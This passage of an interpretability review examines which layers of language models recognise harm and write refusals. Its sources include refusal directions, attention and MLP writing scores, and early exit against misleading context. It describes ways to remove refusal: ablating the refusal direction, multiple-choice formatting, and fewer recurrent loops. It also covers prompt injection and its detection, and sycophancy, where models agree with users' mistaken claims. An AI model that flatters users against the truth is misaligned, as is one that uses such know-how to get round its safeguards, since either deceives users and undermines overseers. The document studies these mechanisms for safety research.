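The late change may not be an error. *Function Induction and Task Generalization* (2025) studies prompts such as "1+1=3, 2+2=5, 3+3=?", where the answer that fits the pattern is 7. Gemma-2-9B seems to do ordinary addition first and add the extra 1 in late layers. On this view, Halawi's prompts also require two steps, classifying the text and then swapping the label, and the late heads carry out the second. Removing the heads that add 1 also made Gemma worse at base-8 arithmetic and a simple cipher, so deleting such heads to make a model more truthful could impair useful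 abilities.

Halawi and colleagues tested a simpler version of this objection, that the model only learns an arbitrary mapping from texts to labels. When they replaced "Positive" and "Negative" with "A" and "B", stopping early no longer beat chance, so the early prediction depends on the ordinary meaning of the labels. But this result also fits the two-step account, whose first step produces the ordinary label.

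### Early exit with a statistical guarantee

If false context does most of its damage in late layers, a model could avoid that damage by stopping earlier, but nobody knows in advance whether the context is false. *Controlling the Risk of Corrupted Contexts for Language Models via Early-Exiting* (Wynn, Jazbec and colleagues, 2026; first released in 2025) reduces this problem to choosing one threshold, $\lambda$. The model stops at the first permitted layer where its top answer has a probability of at least $\lambda$. If no layer reaches that threshold, the system discards the context and uses the model's answer to the question alone.

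They score each case by comparing it with that context-free answer:

$$\ell_c = \ell(\text{answer with context and early exit}) - \ell(\text{answer without context})$$

With a loss of 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, $\ell_c$ is 1 when the context does harm, −1 when it helps and 0 when it makes no difference. The Learn-then-Test procedure uses a calibration set to choose a $\lambda$ that, with high probability, keeps the average of $\ell_c$ on new data below a limit $\varepsilon$. It requires losses between 0 and 1, so earlier work set negative losses to zero, which discards the evidence that context can help. Wynn and colleagues instead rescale the loss to $(\ell_c+1)/2$ and the limit to $(\varepsilon+1)/2$.

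They tested eight classification tasks on four Llama models and one question-answering task on T5-Large, and the average risk stayed within the limit throughout. Compared with the older method of setting negative losses to zero, rescaling at $\varepsilon = 0.05$ needed 53% fewer layers on the classification tasks and up to 81.8% fewer on question answering.

The protection itself was more modest. On question answering, the system discarded only 3.0% of misleading passages, along with 0.9% of helpful ones. When it discarded a misleading passage, the context-free answer was better than the early-exit answer 71% of the time.

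The guarantee also covers only the average over good and bad context. If half the prompts contain helpful examples with an average $\ell_c$ of −0.2, and half false ones with an average of +0.2, the overall risk is zero, even though the false examples do as much harm as before. Wynn and colleagues found that risk on false examples alone could exceed the limit, even with the more conservative method. Harmful requests are probably a small share of ordinary traffic, so failures on them would be even harder to see in an average.

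They also had to forbid exits in the first half of the layers, because early layers often made wrong predictions with high confidence. In a 32-layer model, the first usable exit was layer 16. A jailbreak defense that uses early exit would also have to assume that a refusal is available by that layer.

### Where the analogy with refusal holds and where it fails

This resembles a jailbreak. In both cases, text in the prompt leads the model away from an answer it would otherwise give, and some trace of a better judgement can be read partway through the network. In a preliminary test of prompt injection, where text in the input tells the model to ignore its instructions, Halawi and colleagues also found that GPT-NeoX classified better when stopped at layer 20 than when run to the end.

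Belrose and colleagues replicated overthinking in three more models and used the layer-by-layer predictions to detect injected prompts. *Interpreting Language Model Hidden States at Scale* (2026) repeated the detection test on newer models. Detection had an AUC of at least 0.99 on five classification tasks but was weak on knowledge questions. An unusual sequence of predictions is evidence that the injection changed the model's processing, but it isn't evidence that the model lost a correct answer.

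Sycophancy, in which a model agrees with a user's mistaken claim, is a useful intermediate case because it occurs in chat models under pressure from a user, as jailbreaks do, but there is still a right answer. The evidence that later layers overwrite that answer is mixed. Pandey (2026), in *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway*, used the logit lens to compare trials where the model resisted the user with trials where it gave in. In Gemma-2-2B, the difference between the two peaked at layer 19 of 26 and fell by more than half by the final layer. Mistral-7B showed a similar drop in very late layers, and Llama-3.1-70B showed none. Even in the two smaller models, the drop does not show that the model ever favoured the right answer on trials where it gave in, because the measure only compares the two groups of trials.

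Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) examined this more directly in Llama-3.1-8B. Despite the title of their paper, *When Truth Is Overridden*, they found that once the user had stated a wrong opinion, the model did not develop a strong preference for the correct answer at any layer. Chen, Ying and colleagues (2026) explain why in *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models*. They patched in activations from a run without the opinion and found that the opinion begins to affect the final position at around layer 12, while the answer becomes readable only from layer 17. The opinion therefore biases the choice of answer before the model has formed one that could be overwritten. The exception was pushback with no content, such as "Are you sure?", where a different set of heads suppressed the model's original correct answer.

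The analogy has a deeper problem for refusal. "Positive" and "Negative" are words in the model's vocabulary, so a logit lens can find the right answer at a middle layer, and a model that stops there can output it. A harm signal doesn't correspond to a word in this way, so later layers still have to turn it into "I'm sorry". *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) reports that none of the ten attention heads contributing most to refusal simply copies the harm signal. A model that stops too early may therefore recognise the harm but not refuse. *Running Fewer Loops Removes Refusal Behaviour in Recurrent-Depth Language Models* (2026) reports this in models that pass repeatedly through the same layers.

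In *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal*, Epifantsev, Antipova and colleagues (2026) gave Llama-3.1-8B questions about hazardous biology, chemistry and cybersecurity, with and without multiple-choice options. With options, the probability of the correct letter jumped between layers 15 and 18, while the probability of the refusal token stayed near zero at every layer. Without options, the refusal token's probability rose gradually from about layer 11. The multiple-choice format appears to have prevented a refusal from forming, so later layers had none to overwrite.

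The researchers trained a separate tuned lens for each format, which is a weakness because a lens trained on prompts that the model almost never refuses could learn to give refusal almost no probability, whatever the layer contains. But the refusal signal was also weaker for multiple-choice questions when measured without the lens. At layer 11, before the letter appears, the cosine with the refusal direction was about 0.035 for multiple-choice questions and 0.11 to 0.12 for the open versions of questions the model usually refused. Removing ten heads that promote the answer letters raised the probability of the refusal token from under 1% to about 5%, so the two outputs do compete, although the letter remained far more likely.

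To show that a model "overthinks" on safety, researchers need harmful requests that it ends up answering, and evidence that refusal words scored higher than compliance words at some intermediate layer on those same requests. A high probe score for harm is not enough. Weng and colleagues score refusal by comparing eight tokens, including "I", "Sorry" and "cannot", with eight others, including "Sure" and "Here". Because "I" can also begin a helpful answer, a useful check would be whether the model writes a refusal when its output is taken from that layer. Refusal words must also lose their lead within individual prompts, because the average lead can rise and fall without any one prompt switching from refusal to compliance.

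Removing the later components responsible for the lost refusals should also bring the refusals back, and should restore more of them than removing random components of similar size. It should widen the refusal gap, which is the refusal rate on harmful requests minus the rate on harmless ones. Without that check, a correction could look like a failure. For example, the word "kill" in "How do I kill a Python process?" may produce a harm signal in early layers, and a later layer that cancels it improves the answer. The rise and fall of refusal words in Sarvam-30B comes closest to the required pattern, but Kompella and Mahajan produced it by adding a harm direction at layer 10, so it does not show that the model loses refusals this way on ordinary prompts.

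## From recognising harm to writing a refusal

Whether later layers undo a refusal depends on how the model produces it. The simplest case is a plainly harmful request, which chat models nearly always refuse. Researchers have intervened at many points between such a request and the words "I'm sorry". Their results support both the claim that the model decides to refuse in its middle layers and the seemingly incompatible claim that it writes the refusal in its last layers.

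### A direction in the middle of the network

The claim about the middle layers comes mostly from *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, which covers thirteen open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. Arditi and colleagues computed difference-of-means directions from 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions, at every layer and every formatting token after the instruction. In an 80-layer model, this gives several hundred candidate directions. From the eligible candidates, they chose the one whose removal most lowered the odds of the token that usually opens the model's refusals, often "I". A candidate was eligible only if adding it made the model refuse harmless requests and removing it left the model's output on harmless requests almost unchanged.

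Removing the selected direction at every layer and token position sharply reduced refusal rates on 100 new harmful requests. Adding it at a single layer made the models refuse harmless requests. For example, Gemma 7B refused to list three health benefits of yoga and wrote that yoga "can be dangerous and potentially harmful".

The selected directions came from relative depths between 0.27 (Llama-2 70B) and 0.78 (Qwen 72B), with a median of 0.59. Arditi and colleagues excluded the last fifth of the layers from the search, and the direction selected for Qwen 72B came from layer 62, two layers short of the cut-off. The exclusion was sensible because a direction near the output may simply correspond to the word "I", and removing it would stop the model from writing that word without revealing much about how the model came to refuse. However, it also means the search could find a signal that leads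 to a refusal but not the late layers that put the refusal into words.

A check on Qwen 1.8B, the smallest of the thirteen models, did include the last layers. Removing the direction only at layers 14 to 17 of 24 reduced refusals about as much as removing it everywhere, while removing it only after layer 17 had little effect. The model had apparently already used most of the information in this direction by then, so other directions must have carried most of the refusal signal from layer 18 to the output.

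More than one direction can probably control refusal. *Minionese* (2026), a study of safety across languages, reports that Wollschläger and colleagues found cones of directions that can each control it. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) computes a separate direction for each of eleven kinds of refusal. The directions for safety refusals resembled one another more than those for requests that were unclear or beyond the model's abilities. Still, steering with any of the eleven gave much the same trade-off between refusing more harmful requests and refusing more harmless ones.

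Models also seem to have backup mechanisms for refusal. *Beyond I'm Sorry, I Can't* searches for features whose removal makes a model comply. It uses sparse autoencoders, which break an activation into many features, only a few of which are active at once. In Llama-3.1-8B, 77 of the features it found were inactive on the prompts where removing them mattered. When only the other features were removed, the model answered 372 of 861 harmful requests, compared with about 600 when the inactive ones were removed too. The inactive features probably switch on when earlier ones are removed.

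The same study measured how closely the residual stream matched the refusal direction at each layer. On harmful prompts, the match grew steadily up to the layer the direction came from (layer 13 in Llama-3.1-8B and 16 in Gemma-2-2B). Some of this growth comes from the measurement itself, not only from a refusal signal building up. A direction computed at layer 13 should fit the activations at layer 13 better than those at layer 5, where the model may encode the same information differently.

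### Safety layers

Other researchers have looked for important layers instead of directions. *Safety Layers in Aligned Large Language Models* (2025) identifies a small run of adjacent middle layers as crucial for telling malicious requests from normal ones. According to *Can LLM Safety Be Ensured by Constraining Parameter Regions?* (2026), the method starts with the layers where the activations for harmful and ordinary requests begin to diverge, then rescales the weights of these layers and uses the change in over-refusal to set the boundaries of the range.

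Comparing activations finds where the model recognises harm. The rescaling is a causal test, but it does not show that the layers write refusal. A layer that only strengthened the harm signal would also raise over-refusal, because later layers would turn the stronger signal into more refusals. The location also depends on the dataset used. *Can LLM Safety Be Ensured by Constraining Parameter Regions?* tested this method and three other ways of finding safety-critical weights, and regions found with different datasets overlapped only to a low or moderate degree.

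Two different methods identify similar layers for refusal in Llama-3. *Layer-Aware Representation Filtering* (2025) rescaled one layer at a time and found that refusal was most sensitive to changes in layer 13. The researchers then tested this by using each layer from 11 to 31 to rank ordinary training examples by how much they might weaken safety. Training on the examples ranked highest using layer 13 did the most damage, so that layer was the best guide to which examples a developer should filter out. The direction search by Arditi and colleagues had picked layer 12 in the 8-billion-parameter version. Rescaling works only within a narrow range, however, because changes of more than 0.2 made many layers behave erratically.

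### Judging a request and refusing it

None of this establishes what the middle-layer signal represents. The models that Arditi and colleagues studied refused nearly all the harmful requests and answered nearly all the harmless ones, and they filtered out validation prompts that broke this pattern. Because harmfulness and refusal almost always occur together in this data, a difference between average activations can't separate a representation of harmfulness from a tendency to refuse.

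*LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* tests the distinction causally. Zhao and colleagues asked models whether a request was harmful and told them to answer "Certainly" if it was and "No" if it wasn't. "Certainly" normally opens a helpful reply, while "No" sounds like a refusal, so the usual associations were reversed. Steering along the harmfulness direction led the models to treat harmless requests as harmful, whereas steering along the refusal direction tended to produce refusals without reversing the judgement.

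The harmfulness result is the more convincing of the two, because a general push towards refusal would not produce "Certainly". The refusal result is harder to interpret, because "No" could either answer the question or decline to engage with it. In a discussion of the work, Zhao and colleagues said that without the instruction to choose between the two words, a model steered towards refusal might ignore the question and decline, or might still answer something like "No".

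The two signals can also diverge without steering. Zhao and colleagues found that a model sometimes refuses a request it judges to be harmless. They also found that fine-tuning models to accept harmful instructions had little effect on their internal judgement of harmfulness, so a model can stop refusing and still recognise harm almost as well as before. This leaves open what connects recognition to refusal in a model that does refuse.

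### Measuring how much refusal each module writes

*Attention Sees, MLP Refuses* traces this connection module by module. Weng and colleagues compared 18 pairs of models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families, ranging from 1 to 27 billion parameters. Each pair consists of a base model and an instruct model, the same network before and after assistant training. The researchers used 100 harmful prompts and 100 matched harmless ones.

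Their refusal evidence score, RES, uses the logit lens. Let $z_t(h)$ be the score that the lens gives to token $t$ when it reads the residual stream $h$, and let $\mathcal R$ and $\mathcal C$ be the lists of refusal and compliance words. Then

$$\mathrm{RES}(h) = \log\sum_{r\in\mathcal R} e^{z_r(h)} - \log\sum_{c\in\mathcal C} e^{z_c(h)}$$

A score of 0 means that the two lists are equally likely, and a score of 2 means that the refusal words are together about seven times as likely as the compliance words. The refusal-writing score, RWS, is the change in RES across one module. For the MLP in layer $\ell$,

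$$\mathrm{RWS}^{M}_\ell = \mathrm{RES}(h_{\text{after MLP}}) - \mathrm{RES}(h_{\text{before MLP}})$$

and the score for attention has the same form. Some modules raise refusal words on every prompt, which is no help in refusing the right ones. To remove this general tendency, Weng and colleagues subtract the average score on harmless prompts from the average on harmful prompts:

$$\Delta\mathrm{RWS}_\ell = \overline{\mathrm{RWS}}_{\ell,\text{harmful}} - \overline{\mathrm{RWS}}_{\ell,\text{harmless}}$$

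Suppose an MLP moves RES from −1 to 2 on harmful prompts and from −4 to −3 on harmless ones. Its writing scores are 3 and 1, and their difference of 2 is the part that responds to harm.

In all 36 models, probes detected harm better in attention updates than in MLP updates, averaged over the layers. The gap was largest in early layers, where adding the attention updates also made harmful and harmless prompts easier to separate in the residual stream. This is consistent with how the modules work, since the measurement is taken at the end of the prompt and only attention can bring information there from the words of the request.

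Refusal writing had the opposite pattern. In all 18 instruct models, the MLPs' net contribution, summed over the layers, was larger than attention's. Assistant training increased the MLP contribution in all 18 pairs and the attention contribution in 12.

| Median across the models | Base | Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| Share of positive MLP writing in the final quarter of layers | 23.01% | 63.86% |
| Negative writing divided by positive writing, MLPs | 0.78 | 0.32 |
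| Negative writing divided by positive writing, attention | 1.66 | 1.20 |
| Preference for refusal words over control words, MLPs | 1.10 | 4.20 |
| Preference for refusal words over control words, attention | 0.77 | 1.63 |

If the MLPs spread their writing evenly over the layers, the final quarter would contain about 25% of it, so the base models show no late concentration. The second and third rows measure cancellation. The value for attention stayed above 1 after training, so attention still lowered refusal words more than it raised them. The last two rows compare the refusal list with 16 control lists, and a value of 1 would mean no preference. The rise to 4.20 makes it unlikely that the trained MLPs were just writing more strongly in every direction.

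The gap between attention and MLP probes also widened, mainly because harm became harder to read from the MLP updates. Recognition of harm did not systematically improve.

### How firm is the late concentration?

RES relies on the logit lens, so it would miss a refusal signal that a middle layer encodes in a form that doesn't map closely to words. The share in the final quarter therefore reflects where refusal words gain on compliance words, and the model could do some of the preparation for them much earlier.

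The prompt format also differs between the base and instruct models in the table. Weng and colleagues gave each instruct model its usual chat formatting and measured it just before the answer, but measured base models at the last token of the input. They repeated the comparison on six base-instruct pairs, giving both models in each pair the same plain text that ended in a cue for the assistant's response, and measuring both at the same token.

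| Model | Net MLP writing, base → instruct | Share in final quarter, base → instruct |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.1 → 6.2 | 25% → 23% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 4.9 → 14.7 | 72% → 79% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.7 → 1.1 | 33% → 22% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 3.7 → 4.7 | 50% → 43% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 1.0 → 5.6 | 21% → 61% |
| Gemma-4-12B | −1.7 → 7.8 | 20% → 15% |

Net writing rose in every pair, but the share in the final quarter rose in only two. In the instruct version of Llama-3.1-8B, writing was strongest near the middle of the network, at a relative depth of 0.58. Assistant training therefore makes the MLPs write more refusal whatever the format, but the concentration in late layers seems to depend partly on the chat formatting. Since people normally use these models with that formatting, "written late" is a fair description of an ordinary refusal, but a less reliable one of the trained network in general.

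The choice of words matters less. Weng and colleagues tried four word lists on three models, including one list with only the token "I" and two they derived from each model's own refusals and answers. Assistant training increased net MLP writing in all 12 combinations of model and list. The last layer's MLP made the largest single contribution in 11 of them.

### From attention to the MLPs

The patching experiment mentioned earlier tests whether the MLPs depend on what attention brings in. Weng and colleagues ran a model on a harmless prompt, replaced the attention updates in its recognition layers with those from a matching harmful prompt, and then reset the MLP updates in a set of writing layers. They made both changes only at the position just before the answer. If $T$ is the shift in the final RES caused by the attention patch and $B$ is the part the reset removes, $B/T$ estimates the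 fraction of the effect that depends on those MLPs.

The reset removed 64% of the shift in Llama-3.1-8B and 82% in Gemma-4-12B. In Qwen3-8B it removed 65%, and 69% when the researchers patched in the opposite direction, from a harmless prompt into a harmful one. In Qwen3.5-9B it removed only 19% and 11% for the same two directions, so much of the effect in that model must have reached the output by another route.

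Resetting any late module might weaken a patch, so the study compared the effect of resetting MLPs with that of resetting attention at the same layers, using prompts that were not used to choose those layers.

| Model | Shift removed by resetting MLPs | Shift removed by resetting attention |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 26.5% | −15.4% |
| Qwen3-8B | 79.4% | −34.6% |
| Gemma-4-12B | 82.8% | 19.2% |

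A negative value means the reset made the shift larger. The MLPs carried more of the effect in every model. Llama's figure is much lower than its earlier 64%, perhaps because this test reset only layers 22 and 23, while the earlier one reset layers 14 to 18. If so, the MLPs that respond most to recognition in Llama are in the middle of the network, although the strongest direct push towards refusal words comes at its end.

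The exact choice of layers does not always matter much. In Gemma-4-12B, resetting a random set of later MLPs removed 73.5% of the shift, not far below the 82.3% for the selected set. The gap was much larger in Qwen3-8B, where the random set removed 30.4% and the selected set 65.4%. In Llama the random set removed 49.3%, but three of its five layers were also in the selected set, so that comparison is weak. Across 31 combinations of model and reasoning mode, patching attention in a single layer moved the final refusal score but barely changed the output of the MLP in the same layer, so the response probably builds up over several later MLPs.

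These shifts were large enough to change what some models wrote. The table counts refusals of 100 harmless prompts after patching from harmful ones.

| Model | No patch | Attention patched | Attention patched, MLPs reset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 11 | 24 | 14 |
| Qwen3-8B | 11 | 39 | 14 |
| Gemma-4-12B | 14 | 58 | 16 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 29 | 29 | 31 |

In the opposite direction, Gemma-4-12B answered 4 harmful requests without a patch, 22 with a patch from harmless prompts, and 5 when the MLPs were also reset. But when Qwen3-8B and Gemma-4-12B reasoned before answering, patches at the start of the answer hardly changed their behaviour. By then the model has already written its reasoning, and later tokens can still attend to that text because the patch doesn't remove it.

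### A jump at answer onset

Refusal writing jumps at answer onset in six reasoning models from the Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 families. Weng and colleagues summed $\Delta\mathrm{RWS}$ over all the MLPs a quarter, half and three-quarters of the way through the reasoning, and again at answer onset. The median total at answer onset was 16.76. In Qwen3-8B, the total was at most 1.73 at the three points within the reasoning and 18.72 at answer onset.

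RES is a difference of logarithms, so a value of 16.76 means that the MLPs multiplied the odds of refusal words against compliance words by a factor about 19 million times as large on harmful prompts as on harmless ones. With reasoning switched off, the median at answer onset was 13.94 for the MLPs and −1.47 for attention, so the jump does not require written reasoning.

The probes detected harm less well in the middle of the reasoning than at either end, but always better than chance. The jump at answer onset reflects the writing of refusal words, which may carry out a conclusion that the model reached in its reasoning. Halfway through the reasoning, the next word is unlikely to be "Sorry" or "Sure" even if the model has just written that it must refuse. The lists derived from the models' own refusals are a partial check, since for some models they included "cannot", "unable" and "illegal",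 which could well appear in reasoning. The jump was at least 10 points with every list.

### A harm signal that needs repeating

Sarvam-30B also reasons before it answers. Kompella and Mahajan tracked its refusals using separate directions for harm and refusal. They computed the harm direction from the activations at the end of the request, and the refusal direction from the difference between refused and answered cases at the point where the model outputs its verdict.

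Along the shared harm direction, refused and answered cases differed most at layer 9, by 0.95 standard deviations. The two groups still overlapped a lot, so the strength of the harm signal alone would be a poor predictor of whether the model refuses. The change that accompanies refusal was nearly orthogonal to the harm direction, with a cosine no greater than 0.10 in absolute value at any layer. The length of this change grew from 2.2 at layer 4 to 13.7 at layer 11 and 81.7 at layer 18, the last.

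The growth overstates how much refusal the late layers add, because the residual stream has an unusually large norm at layer 18. The near-zero cosine also compares directions from different token positions, so the harm signal may have changed form as it moved between them. The cosine still rules out a simple account in which the model refuses by amplifying the original harm signal until it reaches the output.

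As described earlier, adding the harm direction once, at layer 10, raised the log-probability of refusal words by 1.70 there but lowered it by 1.31 at the output, from −38.4 to −39.7. Both output values correspond to probabilities far below one in a trillion, possibly because a reasoning model starts with its reasoning. The experiment shows that the boost did not last through the remaining layers, but it is weak evidence that those layers suppress refusal.

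Adding the direction at layer 10 for every generated token made the model refuse 65% of the harmful requests it had otherwise answered (95% interval 50% to 78%), but only 4% of harmless requests. Kompella and Mahajan conclude that Sarvam-30B reaches its refusal over the course of generation and not in one pass through the layers. This is plausible because steering each token can change the reasoning that the model draws on when it answers. Lens readings taken during the reasoning already contained words such as "unfortunately" and "harmful" by layer 9, in English even when the request was in an Indian language.

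They also varied the layer at which they added the direction.

| Layer | 5 | 8 | 10 | 12 | 14 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answered harmful requests that became refusals | 87% | 93% | 80% | 47% | 29% |

The 80% at layer 10 is well above the 65% from the main test at the same layer and strength, so small differences in this table probably mean little. The fall after layer 10 is too large to dismiss, and Kompella and Mahajan take it as a sign that the model commits to refusing or complying around layers 11 and 12, at a relative depth of 0.61 to 0.67.

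How Sarvam-30B routes tokens to experts, the alternative MLPs within a layer, may explain why it refuses unevenly across languages despite a shared harm signal. For each language, the researchers listed the ten experts whose use was most strongly correlated with harm. English shared five to seven of its ten with each Indian language at layer 11, but at most two at layer 18. If mostly different experts produce refusals in Hindi or Tamil, safety training in English may not reach them. This evidence is only correlational, as nobody has tested whether rerouting the tokens would restore the refusals.

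### Decided in the middle and written late

In these studies, "decided" usually means that an intervention works well at a certain depth, which depends on the intervention as well as the model. A harm signal can lead to a refusal only if enough later modules remain to process it, so adding it should work less well towards the end of any network that writes refusal late. Dilution may also contribute. Steering Sarvam-30B at layer 5 produced refusals in 87% of cases, although the difference between refused and answered requests peaked at layer 9. The success at layer 5 does not show that the model normally settles on refusal by then. The sharp drop at later layers more likely marks where the remaining modules stop responding to this direction than where the decision is made.

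Suppose a 24-layer model recognises harm by layer 10, several MLPs between layers 12 and 16 read this signal and add a new one in another direction, and the last layers turn the new signal into "I'm sorry". Removing the harm direction at layer 11 would prevent the refusal, but removing or adding it at layer 18 would have no effect. A logit lens would show "sorry" becoming the top prediction only near the end. A researcher could correctly describe the refusal as determined in the middle layers or as written in the late ones, and no layer in this model suppresses anything.

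Llama-3.1-8B shows much the same pattern. Its best refusal directions come from around layers 12 and 13, the MLPs at layers 14 to 18 pass on most of the effect of patched attention, and its refusal words gain most near the output when it has its usual chat formatting. The intermediate step is the least certain. Chua and colleagues found that the harmfulness and refusal directions in this model were most alike around layer 12, whereas in Sarvam-30B they were nearly unrelated at every layer. The form of the signal that links recognising harm to writing a refusal may therefore differ between models.

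The evidence also covers more models for some steps than for others. The findings that attention recognises harm early and that MLPs write refusal more strongly have the widest support, from 18 pairs of models in three families, though none has more than 27 billion parameters. Arditi and colleagues found directions in the middle layers that control refusal in all thirteen models they tested, which had up to 72 billion parameters, but their search excluded the late layers. Evidence for the link from attention to the MLPs comes from only a handful of models, and the link was weak in Qwen3.5-9B.

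The claim that a harm signal must recur throughout generation is based only on Sarvam-30B. Kompella and Mahajan repeated part of their analysis on Qwen3-30B-A3B, where the strongest contribution to refusal again came from a late MLP module, this time in the last layer (layer 47, counting from 0). But they ran that model without reasoning, so they could not test whether its refusals also depend on repeating the signal from token to token.

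## Whether late layers push against refusal

The last layer of Sarvam-30B is the strongest candidate so far for a layer that suppresses refusal. On the sensitivity measure described earlier, its MLP module pushes refusal words up by 9.5 and its attention module pushes them down by 8.9. If that attention module suppresses refusal, weakening it should turn some harmful answers into refusals.

### Weakening the last layer's attention

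Kompella and Mahajan halved the module's output and reran harmful requests that the model had answered. The model now refused 54% of them and wrongly refused only one of 35 harmless requests. The table compares this with other changes to the same layer. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts ordinary text, so a ratio near 1 means the change did little damage. The shared expert is a part of the MLP module that processes every token.

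| Change in layer 18 | Answered harmful requests that became refusals | Perplexity relative to the unmodified model |
|---|---|---|
| Attention × 0.5 | 54% | 1.09 |
| Attention × 0.25 | 37% | 1.92 |
| MLP module × 2 | 50% (six prompts, degraded text) | 2.16 |
| Shared expert × 3 | 0% | 23.7 |
| Restricted edit of eight attention heads | 3% | 1.01 |
| Removal of four attention heads | 0% | 0.94 |

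Halving the attention was the only change that produced many clean refusals with little damage to the model. Cutting it to a quarter produced fewer refusals and nearly doubled the perplexity. If the module only suppressed refusal, the deeper cut should have produced at least as many refusals, so the module must have other functions too, and part of the 54% may come from disturbing the model. Steering the same model with a random vector had turned about 13% of answered requests into refusals. Kompella and Mahajan report no equivalent control for damping, such as halving a different module of similar size.

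The −8.9 is also an average over requests that the model refused, so the push against refusal was not enough to prevent it in those cases. That push could explain why the model answers other harmful requests only if it were stronger on those requests, or if the push towards refusal were weaker. The attribution does not compare the two groups.

Kompella and Mahajan edited heads that their attribution methods ranked highly, and this produced no more refusals than rerunning the unmodified model, which refused 3% of the time. The opposition to refusal may be spread over many heads. But Kompella and Mahajan note that this was a weaker test than the damping experiment, because most of these runs reached the length limit before the model had either refused or answered.

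The attribution pattern also appears in Kompella and Mahajan's second model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, but the evidence that weakening attention restores refusals comes only from their first. Qwen3-30B-A3B answered 28% of harmful requests in Indian languages and 7% in English. Its attention module at layer 40 of 48 opposes refusal with a score of −10.2, against +10.2 for the MLP module that writes most of the refusal. Damping this attention module left perplexity unchanged, but Kompella and Mahajan give no refusal rate for it. Amplifying the late MLP modules raised refusals by 24 points, to 59%, and amplifying them further broke the model's text.

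Part of the near-perfect balance between these scores may be arithmetic. The final normalisation ignores the overall length of the residual stream, so making the whole stream 1% longer changes no token's score. If $f(h)$ is the refusal score as a function of the final stream $h$, it follows that

$$\nabla f(h)\cdot h = 0$$

The direct sensitivity terms of everything in the residual stream must sum to zero, so if one module's term is +9.5, the rest must total −9.5. A large negative term, or many small ones, would therefore appear even in a model with no mechanism that suppresses refusal. This does not explain why a single attention module scores as low as −8.9, and that score also includes effects that pass through the MLP module.

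### Negative writing by attention

The evidence from Weng and colleagues covers more models. For each kind of module, they add up the negative refusal-writing scores over all layers and divide by the positive ones:

$$C = \frac{\sum_\ell \max(-\Delta\mathrm{RWS}_\ell,\,0)}{\sum_\ell \max(\Delta\mathrm{RWS}_\ell,\,0)}$$

A ratio of 0 means that no layer works against refusal, and a ratio of 1 means that the negative and positive contributions cancel. In the 18 instruct models, the median ratio for attention was still 1.20, down from 1.66 before assistant training.

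$\Delta\mathrm{RWS}$ is a difference between harmful and harmless prompts, so a ratio above 1 doesn't necessarily indicate opposition to refusal. If an attention module raises refusal words by 1 on harmful prompts and by 3 on harmless ones, its $\Delta\mathrm{RWS}$ is −2, even though it favoured refusal both times. The ratio also leaves out the size of the offset. At the start of the answer in the six reasoning models with reasoning switched off, attention offset only about a tenth of the MLPs' contribution, whereas the two nearly balanced in Sarvam-30B.

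Attention's ratio was higher before assistant training, when the models had learned little about refusing. Safety training therefore probably did not create this negative writing, and seems to have reduced it. Weng and colleagues checked that the positive writing favoured refusal words over 16 control lists, but that check does not cover the negative writing. So attention in the same layers might lower any group of words the model is beginning to favour, not just refusal words.

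The patching experiment gives tentative evidence that later layers push against refusal. Patches from harmful prompts caused a shift towards refusal on harmless ones, and in two of the three models, resetting later attention enlarged that shift, so the later attention had been partly counteracting it. This was the right response because the prompts were harmless, and it may have been a general reaction to an unusual internal state.

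Attention can also support refusal. *When Thinking Backfires* (2025) identified attention heads in reasoning models that attend strongly to an empty reasoning section when the request is harmful. The most influential heads were in the lower layers, and removing them reduced refusals more than removing random heads did.

### Late layers temper many predictions

Language models have several late mechanisms that lower a leading prediction regardless of its content. The best understood is an attention head near the end of GPT-2 Small, which McDougall, Conmy and colleagues traced in detail in *Copy Suppression* (2023). After "All's fair in love and", earlier layers predict that "love" will come again. The head detects this prediction, attends back to the earlier "love" and lowers the score for "love" as the next word, which leaves more probability for "war". An ablation that kept only this mechanism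 preserved 76.9% of the head's effect on the output. Other researchers had found heads that seemed to work against the correct answer in narrow tasks, and copy suppression explains these cases too.

*Copying Before Suppression* (2026) found attention heads that make a model less likely to output a repeated name. It found them in models of three sizes, from 160 million to 1 billion parameters. These heads developed later in training than the copying they correct.

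Copy suppression could lower refusal words as a side effect. Many requests contain "I", which opens many refusals and is on the refusal list used by Weng and colleagues, though few contain "sorry". A reasoning model may also write "cannot" several times before its answer begins. Nobody has shown that copy suppression affects a chat model's refusals this way, but if it did, the effect would look like suppression of safety on a logit lens.

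A different mechanism lowers confidence without targeting any particular word. Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, studied "entropy neurons" in the last layer of models with up to 7 billion parameters. These neurons add a large vector in directions that the output matrix maps to almost zero. The vector makes the residual stream longer, so the final normalisation, which divides by that length, shrinks every output score.

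Suppose "Sorry" leads "Sure" by 4 logits, or odds of about 55 to 1. If the entropy neurons double the length of the residual stream, normalisation halves the lead to 2 logits, or about 7 to 1. "Sorry" still ranks first, but its probability has dropped in the last layer without anything acting against refusal. Direct logit attribution misses this effect because it holds the normalisation's divisor fixed. Stolfo and colleagues also found neurons that raise or lower each token's score according to how common the token is, which could make a refusal word more or less likely for reasons unrelated to safety.

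Self-repair, in which the rest of a model compensates for a removed part, complicates ablation experiments. In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) removed one attention head at a time and compared the head's direct contribution to the correct token's score with how much that score fell. If a head directly adds 0.5 and removing it lowers the score by only 0.2, the rest of the model has made up 0.3. The repair was usually incomplete and varied widely between prompts, sometimes exceeding the head's contribution. Perhaps 30% of it came from normalisation, because removing a head usually reduces the residual stream's norm, and normalisation then scales up everything that remains.

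Halving an attention module's update may shorten the stream in the same way. Rescaling the stream cannot change which word is most likely, but it can make a model that samples its words choose that word more often. A fair control for the Sarvam-30B experiment would therefore halve the attention update and then restore the stream to its original length.

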